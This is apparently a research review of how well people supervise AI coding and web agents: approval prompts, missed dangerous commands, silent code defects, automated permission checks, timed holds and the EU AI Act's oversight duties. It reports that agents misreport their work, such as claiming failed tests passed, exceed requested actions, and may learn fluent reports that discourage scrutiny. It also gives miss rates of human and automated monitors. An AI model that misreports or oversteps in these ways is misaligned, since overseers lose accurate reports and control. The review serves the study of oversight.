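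The test environment may have made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no projects or files of their own at risk and could reasonably assume that a practice environment was safe to break. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the command was meant to be obvious.

Rarity probably explains some of the misses. But in the search experiments described earlier, people missed about 30% of targets at 1% or 2% prevalence, while these testers missed 86%. The searchers knew they were looking for tools in pictures, whereas the testers had coding work to finish and nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands.

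Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. As a rough guide, real Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion was about 1.5, which means they were very reluctant to refuse. The Norwegian radiologists' sensitivity was 2.8.

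The drop from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, where people click yes out of habit. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or whether the testers who saw it late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more of them.

Differences between the testers who met the command early and those who met it late could produce the whole drop, even if no one got worse. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, however long they work. If 60% of the testers who met the command early were careful, that group would catch 17%. If only hasty testers got past 50 prompts, the late group would catch 5%. Both effects probably contribute, since people do get used to repeated prompts, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of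 the drop comes from fatigue.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and considers this a sign that many click without reading. Its earlier page *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%.

An attentive user would also have a high approval rate, because most actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a user who refuses every harmful action and nothing else approves 99.9%. Real users refuse far more than 0.1% of actions, presumably because they also refuse harmless actions they don't want.

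A supervisor who catches every harmful action can have the same approval rate as one who refuses prompts at random. Suppose two users each answer 10,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, and each refuses 300, for an approval rate of 97%. One user reads everything and refuses all ten harmful actions, along with 290 that were safe but unnecessary. The other refuses 3% of prompts at random and will probably stop none of the harmful ones.

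Users are much more willing to reject the plans an agent can present before it starts work, and turn down 39% of them. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, since a plan comes once, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes. A user who rejects a plan because they prefer a different design hasn't caught an error, and might still approve a plan that would delete the wrong folder.

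What users do to avoid prompts is better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, so there was no prompt to miss through inattention. Such users had often faced hundreds of prompts per session.

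Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Someone who repeatedly approves the same action may therefore be tired or busy rather than more trusting of the agent. Some workers also found that agents did more than asked within folders they were allowed to access, which no permission prompt would have caught.

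Interruptions are as hard to interpret as approvals. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt nearly twice as often as new ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are actively monitoring, and they may be, but people interrupt for many reasons. Apart from corrections and slowness, the common ones were that the user had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). The higher rate alone therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors, since they may just change their minds more often.

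### Code that looks fine

People can also miss errors when they have plenty of time and are supposed to be checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two others, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, meaning it was wrong but passed the test. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

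Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't (79%), they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in those 43 tasks was almost as high as when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness differed somewhat more, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't.

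One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total wasn't zero. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far people got in all 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
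|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. Very few people skipped checking altogether. The most common failure was checking something too general, such as asking the agent whether its code was right. In five tasks, the proof of the defect was on the screen, but the participant didn't see what it meant.

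Participants who knew Python better fixed many more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents didn't help.

People who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing, which fits with stopping to read and think. But some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that the others would have caught the defect with five more minutes.

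A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed its test, but in only 1 of 11 cases when they had done one task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% by task. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they call it suggestive. If the effect is real, one correct task was enough to make people less careful again, and a good agent completes hundreds of tasks correctly between failures.

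Participants got better with practice or feedback. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions were wrong. They checked about as often as before but chose better things to check. Most people who supervise an agent never get this kind of feedback.

### When the prompt leaves out the clue

Even a careful reader can't catch an error that isn't shown on the screen. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and several steps later asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The prompt shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, so it gives the user no reason to refuse.

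*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of prompt. The table adds sensitivity and criterion, calculated from each group's combined answers.

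| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier actions | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same information, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

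More information made people better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones (higher sensitivity) and readier to refuse (a lower criterion). The greater readiness to refuse mattered more. If the criterion had stayed at 0.75 while sensitivity rose to 1.77, people would have refused only about 55% of unsafe requests. The difference between the two prompts with the most information could be due to chance.

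People approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests even when the screen showed all the relevant facts and they could take as long as they liked to read them. The conditions were easier than in ordinary work, since half the requests were unsafe, the participants had nothing else to do, and the session took about 20 minutes. The fuller approval prompts also at least doubled the time people took to decide. A user who spent 33 seconds on each of the ten or so actions that follow a typical Claude Code prompt would need about five and a half minutes to review them all.

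Real prompts often show as little as the barest version in the experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The `find` command in the ledger example also didn't show what it would affect, because the word "ledger" appeared only in an earlier listing.

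Plain descriptions help people without technical knowledge, but people still have to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 60% of the actions that overstepped and refused 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They took about eight seconds per action.

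Their answers depended heavily on the action. 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, 35% let it read recent bank transactions, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many who allowed the call probably thought it was a good idea. Yan counted every approval of an unrequested action as a failure to block it, but some approvals reflected differences of opinion, so 60% may understate how well people noticed what the assistant was doing.

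### Watching an agent at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and the others glanced at it. They gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. This approach is reasonable when every change can be undone, but the ledger deletion took seconds, so a long run time would not have revealed it.

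*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded when people step in while an agent browses the web. Twenty people each did 20 tasks, half set by the researchers and half chosen by the participants. The 400 runs included 2,748 agent actions. Participants could pause the agent, act themselves and hand control back. On average, the agent took seven actions in 93 seconds on each set task, or about one every 13 seconds, and the person took between one and two.

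People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get an agent out of a loop, or to handle things it couldn't, such as awkward menus. They also stepped in when they realised they wanted something they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and remember the brand they wanted only when the agent picked another. Some stopped the agent in advance because an earlier attempt had gone wrong and they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

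Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how they supervised the agent. Some rarely intervened, some intervened often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some let the agent run and then finished the job themselves. With only 20 people, the boundaries are rough. The researchers also didn't count the errors that people let through, so a participant who rarely intervened could have been inattentive or had an agent that was doing well.

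*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Jingyu Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how well people watch. In one experiment, people supervised an agent on web pages designed to trick visitors, for instance into agreeing to personalised advertising while signing up for something else. Participants could watch each action, override it and let the agent continue. Supervised agents avoided more of the tricks than agents working alone, but people still let some through. Watching was mentally demanding and people's attention narrowed, which is a problem when the trick is a small box elsewhere on the page.

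When people run several agents at once, as they often do, catching an error can depend on luck. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a large technology company run three web tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the children's price and guessed it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two people noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

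In a follow-up study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people finished tasks and asked whether the answers were right. The participants recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The steps that led to the ledger deletion would have seemed reasonable too, since looking for large folders and deleting old files is a sensible way to clear a disk.

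### Errors that users notice in real work

Records of real work contain only the errors somebody noticed. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Ningzhi Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 such moments, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample of 200.

About 90% of these problems only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, and 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven cases, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

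The data leave out any problem that a developer never noticed or fixed without telling the agent, so they don't show that agents almost never do serious harm, or that developers catch it when they do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives an example of an error that such data can miss. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check ended up in more than 170 apps.

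Developers prompted most of the visible corrections. Of the 1,504 problems that the sessions showed being solved, the agent fixed 91% after a developer objected and only 3% without an objection. Ningzhi Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers dealing with these errors as they happen. But the study looked only for problems that a developer had objected to, so it was unlikely to count errors that agents caught by themselves. The 91% therefore reflects how the researchers collected the cases more than how often agents need people to correct them.

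In 38% of cases, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test had passed when it hadn't. A case could count as both. A user who reads only the agent's summary can't tell from it when the agent has misreported its work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became less frequent overall, but these two kinds made up a growing share of them.

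Ningzhi Tang and colleagues cite an analysis by Joachim Baumann and others of about 6,000 sessions in which developers worked with AI agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. Most correction therefore seems to happen after the agent has stopped, when developers can still fix a badly written function but can't recover a deleted file that had no backup.

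### Speed, habit or lack of knowledge?

These studies give little direct evidence about reading speed. Someone answering an approval prompt or reviewing finished code can read for as long as they like, so the agent's pace didn't cause the misses in the experiments by Anthropic, Hossain, Yan or Dissanayake. People may have chosen to read too little, which would need different remedies. Only the live-watching studies put people under time pressure from the agent. They used web agents, at least one of which acted at the slow end of the range for coding agents. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful commands a person catches while an agent's output scrolls past at full speed.

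The remaining explanations fit some results better than others. The table compares the experiments that planted or identified specific errors.

| Study | Share of cases with an error | Errors caught | Most likely reason for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, approval prompts during coding | One prompt per session | 14% | Habit, low stakes or lack of knowledge; can't tell them apart |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% | Lack of knowledge, and checks aimed at the wrong thing |
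| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, finished web tasks | 2 tasks in 3 | 39–65% | Trusting a process that looked reasonable |
| Yan, everyday actions | 7 in 18 | 60% | Haste, or disagreement about what was an error |
| Hossain and colleagues, approval prompts | 1 in 2 | 45–76% | Missing information, then difficulty using it |

The lowest figure comes from the study with the rarest errors, as the prevalence effect would predict. But that study was also the only one where people had no particular reason to expect an error or look for one, so it can't show how much rarity alone contributed.

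Lack of knowledge has the clearest support as a reason people miss errors, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers fixed more defects under the same conditions. An experiment by Hossain and colleagues that changed only what the prompt showed also supports missing information as a reason. The evidence for habit is weaker than the popularity of the term "approval fatigue" suggests. It consists of a comparison between early and late prompts that may have involved different kinds of people, 11 tasks done by six participants, and users' reports about themselves.

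A small change to Anthropic's experiment could show whether testers approved the dangerous command out of habit or because they didn't understand it. Researchers could randomly show the command as either the fifth prompt or the fiftieth, record how long each tester looked at it, and afterwards ask those who approved it what it would have done. Testers who clicked within a second but later explained the danger correctly would have approved it out of habit. Fewer prompts would not have helped testers who studied the command for half a minute and still thought it was safe, because they needed to know more to recognize the danger.

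## Which ways of arranging supervision fit these limits?

Someone who only watches an agent will rarely stop a fast, destructive command, however alert they are. The most helpful arrangements hold such a command until a person or a program has checked it. Breaks, test cases and clearer displays may make a supervisor more attentive, but they help little unless the supervisor also has time to act.

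### The chance of stopping a harmful action

To stop a harmful action, a supervisor has to see it, recognise it as harmful and stop it in time:

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(recognised) × P(stopped in time)

The second probability covers only actions the supervisor has seen, and the third only those they have recognised as harmful.

In this example, a person watches an agent that runs on Claude Opus 5 at full speed and acts every 10 seconds. The values below are assumptions, some better supported than others.

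| Step | Assumed probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.5 | An average reader can read about one word in six, but may choose well |
| Recognised | 0.6 | Hossain's volunteers refused 57% of unsafe requests when the prompt showed the exact action |
| Stopped in time, one fast command | 0.1 | The command takes about two seconds, and the person needs five to ten |
| Stopped in time, slow damage | 0.9 | If wrong invoices go out one by one, most are still unsent when the person responds |

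The supervisor then stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3% of fast harmful commands and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of harmful actions whose damage builds up slowly. Both figures are probably too high, because half the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, and people miss a larger share of harmful actions when they are rare.

The result can't be higher than the lowest of the three probabilities, so even a watcher who saw and recognised everything would stop only 10% of the fast commands. The next table shows how much each arrangement might help with those commands. Most of the changed values are guesses, meant to show which step matters.

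| Arrangement | Seen | Recognised | In time | Fast commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Breaks and rotation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Test cases with feedback | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Condensed records | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4% |
| A 30-second hold with an alert | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Approval of every action | 0.14 for both steps together | | 1 | 14% |
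| Approval of irreversible actions only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 54% |
| An automated halt, then a person decides | 0.83 | 0.6 | 1 | 50% |

In Anthropic's tester study, people refused 14% of dangerous commands. Attention matters more when damage is slow. Raising the chance that a supervisor sees an action from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the share of slow damage stopped from 27% to 38%.

### Breaks, rotation and feedback

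A short rest can restore a watcher's performance, at least in the laboratory. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested this with 266 students, who watched small ovals flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for 1.76 minutes, another watched for a rare letter instead, and a third carried on with the ovals. All three groups then did the oval task. Sensitivity was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

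| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.915 | 0.931 | 499 ms | 517 ms |
| Watched for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 | 505 ms | 538 ms |
| Carried on | 0.908 | 0.883 | 490 ms | 560 ms |

Only the group that rested got better at telling the ovals apart. The letter task slowed the loss of speed but didn't help people tell the ovals apart. In a second experiment, with 521 students and longer watches, performance was again best after rest and worst without an interruption. So a rota that moves people from watching one agent to watching another probably doesn't give them much of a break.

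Psychologists disagree about whether a change of task can replace a rest. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that people gradually lose sight of the goal of watching, and that briefly switching to something else helps them keep it in mind. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, disputed this. Both sides used simple laboratory tasks, and the differences in the table are small, so neither side's results show how long a break a person supervising an agent would need.

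The students who rested saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell think the countdown matters, because waiting for a break to end at an unknown moment can itself require sustained attention. A user who leaves the desk but still watches for an approval prompt is waiting in the same way.

During a proper break, either the agent has to stop or somebody else has to take over. Pausing for two minutes after every 20 adds 10% to the length of a job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks and dividing long or high-stakes jobs into shifts worked by different people. They also suggest that people alternate between doing a task with AI and without it, which would maintain the skill they need to judge the agent's work. A large company could organise this, but a programmer supervising their own agent has nobody to hand over to.

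Feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments and in Dissanayake's coding tasks. But to give feedback, somebody has to know the right answer, and in ordinary supervision usually nobody does.

### Planting test cases

An employer can test supervisors by planting harmful actions among those they review, as airports test screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted actions canaries. They suggest that a supervisor who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

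Planted cases measure how often a supervisor sees and recognises a harmful action, which an approval rate cannot measure. They also make harmful actions more common in what the supervisor reviews. Suppose one real action in 1,000 is harmful and the employer adds one planted case for every 50 real actions. The supervisor then sees a harmful action about 20 times as often and reads about 2% more.

The measurement takes a long time, though. Estimating one person's catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 test cases. If one in 50 actions is a test case and each session has 40 actions, that means 120 sessions. An employer could learn much sooner how a team of 20 performs on average, but not which members need help.

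More frequent targets don't make people reliable, either. Radiologists still missed 30% of the extra cancers that researchers added to their normal work, and the short bursts of frequent targets that helped in the laboratory also increased false alarms. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player still missed a third of them.

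About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Some of the other perfect scores came from blocking nearly everything. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk. They chose to play, had no real files at stake and raced a timer, so the figures are a poor guide to office work. But the figures suggest that a catch rate on planted cases means little without the false-alarm rate.

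Test cases have drawbacks besides the reading time they add. The planted command must be unable to run, even if the supervisor approves it. A supervisor who has seen many fakes may mistake a real emergency for another one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge people's performance. They add that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. They mention a less intrusive sign of trouble, a drop in review time while the approval rate stays the same.

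### Asking only about actions that can't be undone

Most agent actions can be reversed. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In Hossain's experiment, people took about 33 seconds to answer the most informative kind of prompt. At that pace, a supervisor would need more than nine hours to approve 1,000 actions, while an agent acting every 10 seconds would carry them out in less than three. Approving only the eight irreversible actions would cut the work by a factor of 125, to under five minutes.

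The selection also makes harmful actions more common among those a person sees. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and half of the harmful ones are irreversible, about 6% of the irreversible actions are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all actions. In the search experiments, people missed far fewer targets at 10% prevalence than at 1% or 2%, so the higher prevalence may help as much as the shorter queue.

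The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Claude judged each action separately and couldn't always tell a real one from a test. About half the actions came from software engineering, where going back to an earlier version is often easy. An agent that handles a company's correspondence might take an irreversible action every few minutes.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on facts outside the action stream. The `find` command in the ledger example would have been harmless if the company had kept backups. A program that sorts actions by their wording would have to either treat every deletion as irreversible, which means more prompts, or let some dangerous deletions through. If it let one in five through, the 54% in the table would fall to about 43%.

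Developers can instead make more actions reversible. For instance, moving deleted files to a holding folder for a week gives the supervisor that week, rather than two seconds, to notice a mistaken deletion. Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't reach anything important. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, since somebody has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't recall an email that the agent was allowed to send.

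Plans are also worth a person's time because many failures start there. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the original fault. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. This supports having a person read the plan closely and check the first steps. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often early checks would raise false alarms.

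The agent can do some of the selection. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. These questions take little of the user's attention, but they don't cover cases where the agent registers no uncertainty, such as the ledger example.

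### Holding an action for a few seconds

A timed hold is a compromise between watching and approving. The agent announces an irreversible action, waits, and goes ahead unless somebody objects. Many email programs similarly delay outgoing messages for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel them.

Driving research gives a rough idea of how long the wait should be. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, the slowest driver needed about 26 seconds to take over, so a 30-second hold would have been long enough for every driver in the study. Holding eight of every 1,000 actions for 30 seconds adds four minutes to nearly three hours of work, while holding all 1,000 would add more than eight hours.

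If nobody answers, an approval prompt blocks the action, while a hold lets it go ahead. A hold therefore gives no protection when the supervisor is away, and it needs a sound or some other alert. It suits actions that are unwelcome but not disastrous, such as sending an awkward email. Deleting the only copy of a company's accounts should require approval.

Mitchell and colleagues propose making people think during the wait, such as by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or by asking what assumption their approval rests on. In the ledger example, the honest answer would have been "that nobody needs these files", which the bookkeeper would have known was false. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users seem to like a system less when it is designed to prevent over-reliance. People are more likely to think about their answer if the question appears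 eight times in 1,000 actions than if it appears every time.

### Shorter records of what the agent did

A better summary of an agent's output could help supervisors, since nobody can read all of it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one in the last of their three studies. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent's answers were right, using the ordinary record of its steps half the time and a redesigned one the other half. The redesigned record listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and stated the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant step or screenshot.

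| | Ordinary record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error, when people found it | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong, which makes 24 wrong answers per display in total. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 with both the ordinary record and the new display. They rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

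People found the same number of errors about 15% faster, and were more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, a modest improvement in detection could have gone unnoticed. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a better record.

The added confidence may have arisen because the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A summary that an agent or another model writes automatically would have the same weakness. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could, in the longer term, favour reports that discourage a closer look, if developers train agents on users' approvals and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. They don't measure this effect.

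The list of assumptions seems the most promising part. Several participants praised it, and it draws users' attention to facts that they know and the agent doesn't. The line "Assumed that exports older than 30 days are no longer needed" would have given the bookkeeper a better chance of stopping the deletion than any summary of the six commands. But the bookkeeper would have needed to see it before the deletion, whereas participants in this study were reviewing finished work.

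### Letting a program halt the agent first

A program can check each action before the action runs, halt the agent if something looks wrong, and then call a person. It keeps up with the agent's output without the lapses in attention that people have. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends such monitors, with more checking where the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, or the agent is free to choose and combine tools.

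When the program raises an alarm, the supervisor can take ten minutes to respond if the agent has already halted, but has the same few seconds as before if the agent is still working.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, but it has done less well on other material. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of the check on ambiguous cases, cites Anthropic's earlier estimate that the check missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would wrongly halt an agent that acts every 10 seconds about once every 40 minutes. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one halt in six would be justified, compared with one flag in 26 in the earlier example. That is probably often enough for people to keep reading the alerts.

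A person who reviews halted commands can still release harmful ones by mistake. In the table above, the check halts 83% of harmful commands, but a reviewer who recognises only 60% of those releases the rest, so only 50% of all harmful commands stay blocked. Without a reviewer, however, the harmless commands that were halted would stay blocked too. One solution is to let one person release most halted commands but require a second opinion for the most harmful kinds.

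Programs may be especially good at detecting evidence that agents and people overlook. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that a separate judge reading this unused evidence could have caught most of the failures. The word "ledger" was such evidence, and a second model comparing each deletion with earlier file listings might have detected it, working faster than any person could.

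These checks cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that one of Anthropic's systems for checking model output initially added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. Economising on human reviewers is harder. Srikumar and Nguyen note that 71% of analysts in security operations centres, who handle thousands of alerts a day, report burnout.

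### One person with several agents

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can manage. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed it in 2003 and called the result fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. If a robot can be left for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can serve three others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4.

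Here is the same calculation for coding agents that act every 10 seconds, using figures from earlier sections.

| What the person does | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all the output after every ten actions | 100 s | 600 s | 1.2 |
| Reads a tenth of the output | 100 s | 60 s | 2.7 |
| Approves irreversible actions only | 1,250 s | 33 s | 39 |
| The same, with a minute to recall what the agent was doing | 1,250 s | 93 s | 14 |

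Someone who watches live can supervise only one agent, a fan-out of one. An agent that can do irreversible damage at any moment has a neglect time close to zero, so the supervisor can't safely look away from it to check a second one.

The estimate of 39 is much too optimistic, because it holds only if the person has no spare time and requests arrive in an orderly queue. In a 2008 study of simulated drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67% once they counted the time drones spent waiting for attention. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of what was happening and didn't notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only handled exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

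A 67% cut would reduce 39 agents to 13, close to the number left after adding a minute for recall. People seem to need that minute. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 participants each ran three web tasks at once. Eight said they would like to leave an agent running and come back to it, but most found the agent's record wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the right moment to check.

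The formula also treats every interaction as equally good. A person with 14 agents would answer about 39 prompts an hour, nearly all of them harmless, and these are the conditions under which people start approving prompts automatically. Robots that need attention usually get stuck or stop, and waiting does them little harm. But an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working as if nothing were wrong, and the formula doesn't account for machines that should be stopped but don't ask for attention.

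### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. As amended in July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

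- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This is the article's only requirement about how many people must check something.

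None of this applies yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, many agents will fall outside these duties. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that tidies a small company's disk would probably not count as high-risk.

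### Are such duties only nominal?

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 won't achieve much for agents. The article assumes that a person can understand what a system is doing in real time and that its actions can be stopped or reversed. For an automatic emergency stop, someone must specify the trigger in advance, which is difficult when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may not be one after a payment has been sent. The Act also puts most of the burden on the companies that make high-risk systems. Companies that use these systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversight, but have no clear duty to implement the maker's oversight measures.

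Kolt (2026), who co-wrote that analysis, argues more broadly in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work for systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

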